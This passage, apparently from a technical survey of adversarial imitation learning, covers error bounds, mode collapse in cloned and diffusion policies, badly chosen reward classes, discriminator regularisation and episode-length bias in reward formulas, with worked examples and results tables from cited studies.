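Two papers from 2026 prove error bounds that shrink as 1/N instead of 1/√N, but neither bounds the imitation gap directly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyse the maximum-entropy game with rewards that are linear in d features, a fixed entropy weight and full access to the environment. They prove 1/N bounds on two errors. The first is how far the KL divergence between the expert's and the learner's distributions over trajectories exceeds the lowest value that any reward in the class could achieve. The second is the squared error in the reward weights. The result requires that different weights lead to different behaviour, but the expert need not be optimal for any reward in the class, and the demonstrations need not cover every state.

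The return improves more slowly than the divergence. For an expert who acts randomly, the main term in Foster and colleagues' bound is √(6σ²D_H²), where D_H² is the squared Hellinger distance, which is never larger than the KL divergence. If σ² = 100, a divergence of 0.01 allows an imitation gap of 2.4, and a divergence of 0.0001 allows 0.24. The second needs a hundred times as many demonstrations and reduces the gap only tenfold. (If the true reward is in the class, the game also controls the imitation gap directly, without matching the whole distribution.)

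When transitions are deterministic and the class can express the expert, the squared Hellinger distance is of order d/N. Cloning has the same rate when the logarithm of the expert's policy is, up to normalisation, linear in d features. Much like Li and colleagues, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that the choice should depend on whether the reward or the policy is easier to describe.

The game in *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a penalty for each player. The policy player's penalty is τ times the KL divergence from a reference policy, and the reward player's is α/2 times the average squared reward on a mixture of expert and learner data. With τ and α fixed, the duality gap is of order 1/K + 1/N, even for a random expert in an unknown environment. The analysis assumes a convex reward class and value functions that are closed under the planning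 update. The penalties help because they curve the objective, so small errors in the estimates have only a squared effect.

| Result | Quantity bounded | Error from demonstrations | Error from rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-AIL | Imitation gap under the true reward | 1/√N | 1/√K |
| MB-AIL | Largest imitation gap over the reward class | 1/√N, or 1/N without randomness | 1/√K |
| Maximum-entropy game, linear rewards | Excess KL divergence, squared error in weights | 1/N | None, environment known |
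| Game with two penalties | Duality gap of the penalised game | 1/N | 1/K |

In the last row, the learner can do worse than the expert even when the duality gap is zero. In the one-state game, let the expert always play +1, let w lie between −1 and 1, and let the reference policy play both actions equally often. With α = τ = 1, the equilibrium is w = 0.52, and the learner plays +1 only 74% of the time. If the true weight is 1, the learner's expected reward is 0.52 lower than the expert's. With α = τ = 0.1, the difference is only 0.02.

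Smaller penalty weights α and τ bring the equilibrium closer to the expert, but the bound contains factors of 1/α and 1/τ. If reaching an imitation gap of g required both weights to be proportional to g, the number of rollouts and demonstrations would grow as 1/g², as it does without penalties. Zhou and colleagues warn that their rates do not carry over to the ordinary imitation gap, where known lower bounds for random experts rule out rates faster than 1/√N in general.

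## When the expert behaves in several different ways

Experts often act randomly because a task has several good solutions. A driver may pass an obstacle on the left on some days and on the right on others, and demonstrations from a group of people vary even more. Each distinct way of doing the task is called a mode, and an expert with more than one mode is called multimodal.

In theory, the learner reproduces all of the expert's modes in the right proportions. When every policy and every reward is allowed, the learner's occupancy measure equals the expert's at equilibrium, so if the expert passes on the left on 70% of drives, the learner does too.

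This result holds only when the reward class is rich enough, the policy is flexible enough, and training reaches the equilibrium. It also applies only to single steps, not to whole routes.

### Averages that hide a tree

Suppose a tree stands at x = 0, and the expert passes it half the time at x = −1 and half the time at x = 1. If x is the only feature, the expert's feature expectation is 0. Driving straight into the tree also gives 0, so the payoff is zero under every allowed reward. Always passing on the left is safe, but its feature expectation is −1, which doesn't match the expert's.

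| Policy | Average of x | Average of x² | Hits the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0 | 1 | Never |
| Straight ahead | 0 | 0 | Always |
| Always left | −1 | 1 | Never |
| x = −2, 0 or 2, with probabilities 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8 | 0 | 1 | 75% of drives |

Adding x² as a second feature distinguishes the straight path from the expert's behavior. If the road ends at −1 and 1, the two features are enough, because matching an average x² of 1 requires the learner to be at an edge on every drive, and matching an average x of 0 then requires it to use both edges equally. On a wider road, the policy in the last row matches both features and still hits the tree on three drives out of four. Adding x⁴ would distinguish that policy from the expert too, and a feature that records collisions would distinguish any policy that crashes.

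Behavioural cloning has the same problem if it minimises squared error. When the expert steers −1 or 1 equally often, predicting *a* gives an average squared error of *a*² + 1, which is smallest at *a* = 0.

Swamy and colleagues tested this in a simulated forest, where an operator taught a drone to fly between trees by demonstrating many different ways around them. She wanted it to get through safely and didn't mind where it came out. Although DAgger can query the expert, it still fits the average of the answers, and its drone flew into the first tree it reached.

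Their alternative, DAeQuIL (DAgger-esque Qu-moment Imitation Learning), replaces DAgger's fixed loss with a reward player.

1. Train a first policy by cloning.
2. Run the policy and ask the expert for an action in each state it visits.
3. Find the function f under which the expert's actions lead the learner's by the most in those states.
4. Retrain the policy to close the leads under all the functions found so far, each in the states from its own round. A cloning loss and a regulariser keep the changes gradual.
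5. Return to step 2 until the lead is small.

The operator supplied two moments for the forest: a warning that a tree is directly ahead and the absolute change in heading. If the expert swerves 30° left and 30° right equally often, the average change is 0° but the average absolute change is 30°, so the two directions don't cancel. DAeQuIL's policies flew much further into the forest than DAgger's. On a rocket-landing task where cloning alone nearly matched the expert, the two methods performed about equally well.

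The improvement in the forest depended on the operator knowing which moments to supply. Moments based on the absolute change in heading prevent the learner from averaging left and right swerves, but they don't require it to keep both modes, because a drone that always swerves left also matches them.

### A policy that can express only one mode

A policy network that outputs a single bell curve cannot represent two separate modes, just as the learner limited to the moments (p, p²) could not match its expert. The behaviour it learns instead depends on the divergence it minimises.

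Suppose the expert's position follows an equal mix of two bell curves, centred at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The table compares two single bell curves that the learner might adopt. The wide one matches the expert's overall mean (0) and standard deviation (1.02), and the narrow one copies the expert's right-hand curve.

| Divergence | Wide curve | Narrow curve |
|---|---|---|
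| Forward KL, KL(ρ_E‖ρ_π) | 0.94 | 24.3 |
| Reverse KL, KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) | 3.7 | 0.69 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.51 | 0.43 |

The forward KL is large wherever the expert goes often and the learner rarely does, so minimising it produces the wide curve. The learner with this curve comes within 0.5 of the tree on 38% of drives. Cloning by maximum likelihood also minimises a forward KL, so it averages in the same way. The reverse KL is large wherever the learner goes often and the expert rarely does, so minimising it favours a single safe mode.

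The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which GAIL minimises, is also lower for the narrow curve here, but only slightly. If the modes were closer together, it would be lower for the wide curve.

Rare modes are especially easy to lose. If the expert uses one mode 10% of the time and the learner never uses it, the forward KL is infinite, but the reverse KL is only 0.11 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 0.07 out of a maximum of 1.39.

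### How training loses a mode

A policy that can express every mode may still lose some during training, because the policy player's best response to a fixed reward may use just one of several equally good modes.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this effect in ordinary reinforcement learning. They consider a policy that chooses among final outcomes with probabilities pᵢ and follows the exact gradient of its expected return. Let aᵢ be the reward of outcome i minus the policy's average reward. Then

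d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

Suppose three outcomes have rewards 1, 1 and 0 and start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Both good outcomes have a = 0.2, but the more common one gains probability faster because 0.5 × 0.2 is more than 0.3 × 0.2. When the bad outcome has fallen to about 1%, the good ones are at 78% and 21%.

If every outcome has the same reward, each aᵢ in Sinha and colleagues' equation is zero, so the probabilities stay where they are, apart from sampling noise. This is an exception to their conclusion that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal. An entropy bonus also pushes the probabilities towards equality, but it did not prevent collapse in their experiments. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, a standard policy-gradient method with an entropy bonus put most of its probability on one region.

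They fix this by dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. On the grid, the policy then found all four regions, and its distance from the target distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003. The improvement was much smaller on a four-dimensional grid.

In imitation learning, the reward player provides a similar correction by changing the reward. As the learner uses a mode less, the discriminator's reward for that mode rises. The next table applies the equation to an expert who uses two routes equally, with the GAIL reward from a perfect discriminator. The third column is how fast the log ratio of the two routes' probabilities moves back towards zero.

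| Learner's share of the rarer route | Reward for that route | Speed of correction | Chance that 100 drives include none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.79 | 0.243 | Under 0.01% |
| 1% | 3.93 | 0.070 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 6.22 | 0.012 | 90% |

The reward for the missing route keeps rising, but the correction slows down because the policy gradient multiplies that reward by the route's probability. A batch with no examples of the route provides no information about it for the update. So even with a perfect discriminator, the learner may not recover a mode it has almost lost. A real discriminator also lags behind the policy, so the learner can overshoot towards whichever mode currently has the higher reward.

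### Averaging, dropping and latent codes

A flexible discriminator discourages GAIL from averaging modes, despite GAIL's reputation for doing so. The expert never drives into the tree, so the best discriminator outputs D = 0 there and the reward is zero, the lowest possible. GAIL can still average if the discriminator is too simple to separate the middle from the sides, or if the policy is a single bell curve and the modes are close together. Its more common failure is dropping modes. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Igl, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes adversarial training as prone to this.

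The clearest evidence comes from Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*. They mixed demonstrations of different tasks, shuffled the state-action pairs and removed all labels. The table compares GAIL with their method, which gives the policy an extra input called a latent code.

| Demonstrations | GAIL | With a latent code |
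|---|---|---|
| Arm reaching for 2 targets | Reaches 1 | Reaches both |
| Arm reaching for 4 targets | Reaches 2 | Reaches all 4 |
| Walker running forwards, running backwards and jumping | Only jumps | Does all three about as well as the experts |
| Humanoid running forwards, running backwards and balancing | Only balances | Does all three, but runs backwards less well |

In the two-target task, the arm trained with GAIL went to one of the targets rather than to a point between them. The walker jumped instead of blending forward and backward running.

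The code c is drawn at random, and a further network q tries to recover it from the learner's states and actions. The policy's reward becomes

−log(1 − D(s,a)) + λ log q(c|s,a),

written here with the GAIL reward from the previous sections. The second term is highest when behaviour under one code is easy to tell from behaviour under another, so the policy has a reason to use different modes for different codes. InfoGAIL, which Li, Song and Ermon developed at about the same time, uses a similar method to find driving styles in unlabelled human data.

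The extra term rewards behaviour that is easy to distinguish, whether or not the expert ever behaved that way. Hausman and colleagues found that two codes produced two different paths even when there was a single target and every demonstration reached it the same way. The number of codes also matters. A continuous code removes the need to choose a number, but with it the policy reached only two of the four targets. If the codes are equally likely but the expert's modes are not, giving each mode one code reproduces the modes in the wrong proportions.

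Labelling the demonstrations by mode removes some of this guesswork. Triple-GAIL, for instance, trains on labelled demonstrations and adds a third network that selects the mode to use.

### Two routes through one junction

A learner can match the expert's occupancy measure exactly and still mix up the expert's modes. Suppose two routes cross at a junction J. The expert drives from A through J to C half the time and from B through J to D the other half. The learner starts at A or B equally often, but at J it chooses C or D with equal probability, regardless of where it started.

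Both drivers visit every place equally often and turn each way at J equally often, so a classifier that receives one state-action pair at a time can do no better than chance. But the learner drives from A to D or from B to C half the time, which the expert never does. A classifier that receives whole trajectories can label those trips as the learner's and all others as the expert's. With equal numbers of trajectories from each driver, it correctly labels every expert trajectory and half of the learner's, or 75% overall.

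The swap is harmless if the true reward is a sum of rewards for single states and actions, because equal occupancy measures then give equal returns. Converting a mixed policy into an ordinary one by dividing occupancy measures can produce this swap without changing the return. But if the driver picks up passengers at A who want to go to C, the swap is a serious mistake. It also matters in a traffic simulator, which is meant to reproduce realistic journeys.

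One solution is to include the starting point in the state. The learner's actions at J then differ from the expert's, and the ordinary classifier can detect the difference. Alternatively, the classifier can receive a longer stretch of the trajectory. Three successive states reveal the swap, but pairs do not, since both drivers go from A to J and from J to C. If the two routes shared a longer road, the window would have to cover all of it. The policy also needs some memory of where it came from, or a latent code that stays fixed for the whole drive, because otherwise it cannot correct the mistake that the classifier finds.

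Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting can in principle detect such swaps because it classifies whole trajectories. Li, Vlastelica and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations*, used windows of successive observations for a related problem, in which a robot repeats one safe part of a motion and never completes the rest. Longer windows make the discriminator's task easier, but with the usual losses an overly accurate discriminator gives the policy almost no guidance, so they combined the windows with a Wasserstein loss. They recorded demonstrations by carrying a four-legged robot through each motion by hand. With both changes, the real robot learned a backflip.

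### When the learner cannot see the reason

Sometimes the expert seems to have several modes only because the learner lacks information. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a five-armed slot machine. One arm is correct for the whole episode, and only the expert knows which. After each pull, both the expert and the learner get feedback on whether the arm was correct, but the feedback is sometimes wrong.

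Over many episodes the expert pulls all five arms equally often. A learner that reproduced only these proportions would be right 20% of the time. To do better, it has to try different arms and use the signals to work out which is correct.

A cloned policy can fail at this even when it has access to the whole episode so far. In the demonstrations, the expert's past pulls are strong evidence about the correct arm. The cloned policy treats its own past pulls as the same kind of evidence, although it chose the first one at random. Suppose the expert pulls the correct arm 90% of the time, the signal is wrong 40% of the time, and the learner's first pull gets a negative signal. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this arm is correct is 14%. If the learner treats its pull as the expert's, its estimate is 86%, and it pulls the same arm again.

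Repeated pulls can make this worse. With these numbers, each further pull of a wrong arm makes the cloned learner more confident on average, unless the signal is right at least 98% of the time. Swamy and colleagues found the same kind of sharp threshold in their simulations. The cloned learner matched the expert on one side of it, but on the other it kept pulling its first arm and was still right only 20% of the time after 2,000 steps.

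Methods that train on the learner's own trajectories avoid this problem, whether they query the expert or play the game in a simulator. They matched the expert in the long run whenever the signal carried any information. The theory assumes that the policy has memory, that the learner can recover from its mistakes, and that it can eventually identify the hidden context. In simulated control tasks with hidden information, these methods used the history to identify the context, while off-policy methods such as cloning did worse when given the history.

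### Types inferred from the future

Hierarchical policies are designed to recover the reasons behind the expert's choices. During training, an encoder summarises a complete recorded trajectory as a type, such as "turns left" or "drives aggressively", and the policy uses the type to reproduce the trajectory. At test time the future is unknown, so a second network, the prior, draws a type at random.

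Igl and colleagues show how this can go wrong at a traffic light. The encoder can store "stops" or "goes" in the type, and the policy can then reproduce every recording without using the light's color. At test time, the prior may draw "goes" when the light is red. The type should record only what the driver decides, such as which way to turn, not events outside the driver's control.

In part of each batch, Robust Type Conditioning (RTC) trains the policy on types drawn from the prior. These drives have no recorded trajectory to be compared with, so a discriminator scores them instead. If the policy follows a randomly drawn "goes" type through a red light, the discriminator penalises the unrealistic driving.

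The test of RTC used 487,000 nine-second recordings of real traffic. The baseline is MGAIL, a version of GAIL that differentiates through the simulator. InfoMGAIL adds latent codes, and Symphony uses future lane segments as hand-designed types. In the table, "distance" is the average distance from the recorded drive to the closest of 16 simulated ones, and "turn mismatch" is how far the simulated distribution of turns is from the real one, times 1,000.

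| Method | Drives with a collision | Distance | Turn mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGAIL | 5.4% | 1.34 m | 1.32 |
| InfoMGAIL, discrete codes | 4.8% | 1.35 m | 0.77 |
| Symphony | 6.4% | 1.40 m | 0.97 |
| Hierarchy without RTC | 35.1% | 1.12 m | 1.76 |
| RTC, continuous types | 4.2% | 1.15 m | 0.43 |

The collision rate in the recordings was 1.2%. Without RTC, the hierarchy could produce drives close to the recorded ones but had five to nine times as many collisions as the other methods. RTC kept most of that variety and had the fewest collisions of the methods in the table. The collision figures are stronger evidence than the turn mismatch figures, which varied widely between training runs for some methods.

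Latent codes helped less. Igl and colleagues explain that the extra term makes the policy use the code but doesn't penalise it for missing one of the expert's modes. A hierarchy has to reproduce each recorded trajectory from that trajectory's type, so missing a mode increases the training loss.

### Modes in generative cloning

Modern cloning methods avoid averaging by turning random noise into actions, so different noise can lead to different modes. They approximately minimise the forward KL, so in theory they should cover everything the expert does, but two papers from 2026 explain why they may not.

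Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, studied two designs. The first passes noise through a latent code, which must carry enough information to identify the mode. For 16 equally likely modes, that is log 16, or about 2.8 nats. Training usually includes a penalty, with weight β, that keeps the code close to its prior. This caps the information at a constant divided by β. They conclude that β = 10, the default in the widely used method ACT, probably produces policies with a single mode.

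The second design, which includes diffusion policies, turns noise directly into actions. A smooth function cannot jump between distant modes, so it must either change very steeply or turn some of the noise into actions between the modes, which may be invalid. On two navigation tasks where the learned function was steep, the policy succeeded 99% to 100% of the time. On two where it was flatter, about half of the noise between modes led to invalid paths, and success fell to 47% and 41%. Ordinary regression averaged the modes and failed every time on all four tasks.

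Datres and colleagues also compared averaging modes with dropping one on a real surgical robot that could grasp tissue in two ways. A regression policy that averaged the two never succeeded, while a policy that had collapsed to one of them succeeded 85% of the time. A learner that drops a mode can therefore still earn a high return, so success rates alone may not reveal the loss. Many benchmarks cannot reveal it either, because they have few states with more than one mode. In five common simulation benchmarks, the estimated number of modes per state was between 1.0 and 1.2, and regression remained competitive.

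In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that diffusion policies can drop modes even when the data are perfectly balanced. A diffusion policy starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a sequence of actions remains. In the Push-T task, a robot must rotate a T-shaped block by 180° and can do so in either direction. The researchers trained 10 policies, pairing each demonstration with its mirror image in every training batch. On average, 97.6% of a policy's runs went in its preferred direction, and eight of the policies never used the other direction in 50 runs. The preferred direction varied between policies, so the task itself did not favour either.

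To find the cause, they built an ideal denoiser directly from the demonstrations. With the same sampling procedure, it produced both directions about equally, so the problem was in what the networks had learned. Training pairs each action sequence with random noise, and in a low-dimensional action space the noisy versions of the two modes overlap heavily. The network learns an average response where they overlap and does not separate the modes strongly enough as the noise disappears. A small random imbalance can then send nearly every sample to one side.

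Their remedy matches each batch of action sequences to nearby noise samples, so that different regions of noise lead to different modes. It needs no labels and leaves the network unchanged.

| Task | Least-used mode, before | After | Task score, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 2% | 35% | 95% | 95% |
| Stack blocks | 3% | 20% | 97% | 97% |
| Place shoe (four modes) | 0% | 16% | 100% | 93% |
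| Rotate QR code (four modes) | 0% | 11% | 87% | 73% |
| Real humanoid, fruit to plate | 0% | 50% | 75% | 60% |

Success rates on the four-mode tasks are lower mainly because the policies perform the recovered modes less reliably. In the QR-code task, the policy succeeded only 40% of the time when it used the recovered mode. The timing of the matching also mattered, as starting it at epoch 100 of Push-T training instead of epoch 50 raised the preferred direction's share from 65% to 77%.

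Fine-tuning can remove modes that cloning has preserved. Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, note that reinforcement learning often reduces a diffusion policy to a single high-reward behaviour. Their method adds a latent code that steers the policy's noise, and rewards the policy when the code can be inferred from the states the robot visits. They use states because different actions don't always produce different behaviour. For instance, an arm with spare joints can move its joints in several ways while its hand follows the same path. They train with this reward alone at first and add the task reward later, since a strong task reward could eliminate modes before the code can control them.

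## When the reward class is badly chosen

In the tree example, the learner crashed with a payoff of zero because the reward player's only feature was the position x. Adding features fixed that problem, but a larger reward class can cause new ones, as can the formula that turns a discriminator's output into a reward.

### Rewards that leave something out

Syed and Schapire measure how badly a set of features fits the true reward r by the representation error:

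ε_R = min over w of max over s of |r(s) − w·φ(s)|

This is the largest error that remains after choosing the best weights. To see what it costs, take those weights and split the true reward into w·φ and a remainder. The remainder is never larger than ε_R at any step, so it changes each player's return by at most ε_R/(1−γ). If the learner comes within ε of the expert under w·φ, then

J_r(π_E) − J_r(π) ≤ ε + 2ε_R/(1−γ).

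Suppose the true reward is 0.2 for being in the right lane plus 0.2 times the speed, minus 0.6 in a collision, and the designer leaves collisions out of the features. If the remaining features include a constant, the closest available reward subtracts 0.3 at every step. This reward is 0.3 too low without a collision and 0.3 too high with one, so ε_R = 0.3. With γ = 0.9 and an expert that never collides, a learner can match the expert on every listed feature, collide at every step, and earn a discounted return 0.6 × 10 = 6 lower, while the payoff of the game stays at zero.

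More demonstrations cannot correct for a badly chosen reward class. In Ho and Ermon's experiments on Ant, the linear methods scored below the random policy's return of −70 at every dataset size tested.

| Expert trajectories | Linear, length at most 1 | Linear, non-negative | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 |
| 11 | −4,463 | −6,252 | 3,307 |
| 18 | −5,149 | −3,067 | 3,034 |
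| 25 | −5,122 | −3,271 | 4,133 |

The methods shared a policy network and a simulation budget, so the reward class is the likely cause. But Ho and Ermon do not report how closely the Ant policies matched the expert's features, so poor optimisation may have contributed.

The fix for a badly chosen reward class is to add features, including the negative of any feature whose sign is uncertain, or to replace the features with a neural network.

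### Rewards that fit only the sample

A network can instead be too flexible. In a continuous task, exact states almost never recur, so a flexible enough discriminator can output 1 on every demonstrated pair and 0 everywhere else. The GAIL reward, −log(1 − D), is then 0 wherever the learner goes, as if the learner had to match a finite sample exactly. The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at its maximum of 1.39 whether the learner is close to the expert or far away, so small improvements don't increase the reward.

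Even with unlimited data, the reward flattens when the learner is far from the expert. Suppose the expert's position follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the learner's follows the same curve shifted to the left. For a perfect discriminator, the table gives the GAIL reward at the centre of the learner's curve and how steeply that reward rises towards the expert.

| Distance between the curves | Reward | Slope |
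|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 0.00000002 | 0.0000001 |

If the reward player may only choose functions whose slope never exceeds 1, its best choice here is the position itself. That reward has a slope of 1 at every distance, so it always gives the learner a direction to move in. Zhou and colleagues point out that their quadratic penalty, which limits the size of the reward rather than its slope, does not necessarily make the reward smooth.

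Two common regularisers limit the slope of the discriminator. A gradient penalty penalises the discriminator when its slope differs from a target, usually 1, at points between the expert's data and the learner's. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, so no matrix can increase the distance between two inputs. Researchers also use general methods from supervised learning, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights towards zero.

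*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) compared seven regularisers as part of a study that trained more than 500,000 agents. The ten tasks used five simulated walking and running robots and a five-fingered hand that turned a pen, opened a door or hammered a nail. Each agent had 11 demonstrations and randomly drawn settings. The researchers scored each method by the 95th percentile of its runs, roughly what a user could expect from the best of 13 random configurations.

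Spectral normalisation did best overall. The gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay were only slightly worse, and about equally good. This surprised the researchers, who had not seen dropout or weight decay used in earlier adversarial imitation work. The best weight decay was also far stronger than in ordinary supervised learning.

On the four easiest tasks (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant), regularisation added little or nothing once the other settings were good. An earlier study had called the gradient penalty necessary on these tasks, but it had tried only one configuration. Regularisers helped more on Humanoid and the hand tasks, and most of all with human demonstrations, where smaller discriminators also worked better. Orsini and colleagues infer that a discriminator overfits more easily to quirks in human demonstrations than to quirks in those from trained policies.

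Lowering the discriminator's learning rate can partly replace regularising it. Without a regulariser that acts inside the network, the discriminator's best learning rate was 0.000001, at least a hundred times lower than the policy's. A study that varied the regulariser but kept the learning rate fixed could therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

The ranking does not hold on every task either. Chirra and colleagues tested five options on three simplified Atari games, using settings from Orsini and colleagues. Chirra and colleagues found DAIL's reward formula through an automated search. Scores are averages over the games, with 0 for a random policy and 1 for the expert.

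| Regulariser | GAIL | DAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus for the discriminator | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |

Spectral normalisation, the best choice in the larger study, was by far the worst for GAIL here, and GAIL did best with no regulariser. The best regulariser therefore has to be found by trial for each task and reward formula.

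### Irrelevant cues

The expert's data and the learner's can differ in ways that have nothing to do with the task, such as the brightness of the camera image. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) explains why these differences cause more trouble as the learner improves. At first the discriminator can tell the learner from the expert by their behaviour. Once the learner behaves much like the expert, only the irrelevant differences still separate them, so the discriminator relies on those. The reward then stops reflecting what the learner does, and performance falls.

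In experments with simulated robot arms, camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task, GAIL learned to lift a red block but failed when the scene also contained two blocks irrelevant to the task. The discriminators had memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations. When training episodes started from those same positions, the discriminators could no longer use them to tell the policy's attempts from the demonstrations, and a strengthened version of GAIL did much better.

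General regularisers do not solve this. Spectral normalisation helped GAIL slightly, but GAIL still failed with the extra blocks. The discriminator needs the blocks' positions to evaluate a lift, and limiting its slope does not help it identify which block matters. A stronger regulariser can make the problem worse if the irrelevant cue is easier to learn.

Their method, TRAIL, uses the first ten frames of each episode. Neither player has done anything useful by then, so only irrelevant cues can tell the frames apart. Let G be the discriminator's usual log-likelihood. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these early frames correctly, it maximises

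G(ordinary frames) − G(early frames),

which trains it to forget whatever separates the early frames.

TRAIL also restarts an episode once the discriminator's score has stayed above the episode's median for ten consecutive steps. Otherwise, a successful learner would fill its data with successes, and the discriminator could no longer use success to distinguish the expert from the learner. The strengthened GAIL has this early stopping but not the early-frame term. The table gives the best return in the first 12 hours of training, out of a possible 200. "Distorted" means the researchers randomly changed the images' colours, cropping and rotation during training.

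| Task | Method | Distorted images | Original images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | GAIL with early stopping | 165 | 115 |
| Lift | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Lift with extra blocks | GAIL with early stopping | 30 | 5 |
| Lift with extra blocks | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

With the extra blocks, TRAIL needed both the early-frame term and the distorted images. It also worked when the expert's gripper had a different colour from the learner's. TRAIL performed well with 1 to 20 early frames and gradually worse with more, presumably because later frames contain real task behaviour. The method depends on the irrelevant differences being visible early, and Żołna and colleagues acknowledge that suitable frames could be hard or impossible to find if those differences change during an episode.

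*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) penalizes the discriminator for relying on cues whose reliability varies. It assumes that the data come from several settings, such as different demonstrators or different past policies. The method multiplies the discriminator's output by a number w, which is normally 1. If a slightly larger or smaller w would improve the classification in one setting, the discriminator is underconfident or overconfident there, which suggests that it relies on a cue that does not hold equally well everywhere. The penalty is the squared slope of the loss with respect to w, measured at w = 1.

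They tested it with ten expert trajectories per task, using a version of GAIL that also learns from stored past data.

| Task | Expert | No penalty | Gradient penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,304 | 2,163 | 3,292 | 4,291 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,019 | 942 | 1,983 | 2,353 |
| Hopper | 1,710 | 3,080 | 2,819 | 3,316 |
| Walker | 3,985 | 3,129 | 3,076 | 3,705 |

Average returns were higher with the invariance penalty on every task, but the Ant returns had standard deviations above 1,200. On Hopper, all three learners far exceeded the expert, so their returns are a poor measure of how well they imitated it. Ovinnikov and Buhmann also report a consistent benefit in a simple navigation task, but their numbers are mixed. With two discriminator updates per round, GAIL did better without the penalty than with it at any of the four strengths tested.

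### Rewards that pay for time

In a task that never ends, every policy has the same discounted number of steps, 1/(1−γ), so adding a constant to the reward changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the payoff unchanged. But many tasks end, and software usually gives zero reward after the end, as IQ-Learn does. A positive constant then favours long episodes, and a negative constant favours short ones.

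Suppose the discriminator cannot distinguish the learner from the expert and outputs D = 1/2 everywhere. The learner can finish the task in 10 steps or idle for 100 steps. The table gives the undiscounted return of each choice under four reward formulas, with ℓ = log D − log(1 − D).

| Reward | Per step | Finish in 10 | Idle for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), GAIL | 0.69 | 6.9 | 69.3 |
| log D | −0.69 | −6.9 | −69.3 |
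| ℓ, AIRL | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ½ D (1 + tanh ℓ), DAIL | 0.25 | 2.5 | 25 |

Under the GAIL reward, idling yields ten times as much reward as finishing. Under log D, the learner does best by ending the episode as soon as it can, even by falling over. AIRL's reward is zero at D = 1/2, but early in training the discriminator easily recognises the learner, so most rewards are negative. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) notes that agents at this stage often learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

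Their example of idling has two states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The learner goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again, and then to the goal. Moves from 1 to 2 make up half of the expert's steps and half of the learner's, so the best discriminator outputs 1/2 for that move and the reward is 0.69. The final move makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the learner's, so the discriminator outputs 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. The expert never moves back, so the reward for that move is 0. With γ = 0.99, the learner's detour has a return of 2.44, higher than the direct route's 1.78.

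The detour would have the lower return only if the reward for the first move were below 0.022. The problem would remain even if the learner copied the expert exactly. Both of the expert's moves would then have a reward of 0.69, and adding one loop would still raise the return from 1.38 to 2.05.

In some tasks this bias helps, which can make a method look better than it is. Hopper is a one-legged robot whose true reward includes a bonus for staying upright. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a constant output of 0.5 and trained a policy on the resulting reward. Without any demonstrations, the policy reached a return of about 1,000, a third of the expert's and more than behavioural cloning achieved. Orsini and colleagues also found that the GAIL reward did much better than the others across five tasks in which better behaviour leads to longer episodes, but its advantage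 disappeared once they corrected the bias.

#### Giving the end state its own reward

Kostrikov and colleagues' correction is to let the discriminator judge what happens after the end. A finished episode moves to an absorbing state, where it stays forever. An extra input to the networks is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and the discriminator learns a reward r_end for it. The return from the last real step becomes

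r(s_T,a_T) + γ r_end / (1−γ).

With D = 1/2 everywhere and γ = 0.99, finishing in 10 steps and idling forever both return 0.69/0.01 = 69.3, so the constant reward no longer favors either one. If the expert finishes sooner than the learner, the absorbing state is more common in the expert's data than in the learner's, so D rises above 1/2 there and the reward for finishing increases.

They tested the correction with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. With 600 human demonstrations and the GAIL reward, the learner failed completely without the correction and learned quickly with it. They could have computed the infinite sum directly from the formula, but training was much more stable when they stored the end-state transitions and learned the value from them. According to *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial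 imitation learning* (2021), the correction has the drawback of turning a finite task into an infinite one and requiring extra code around the environment.

#### What the automated search found

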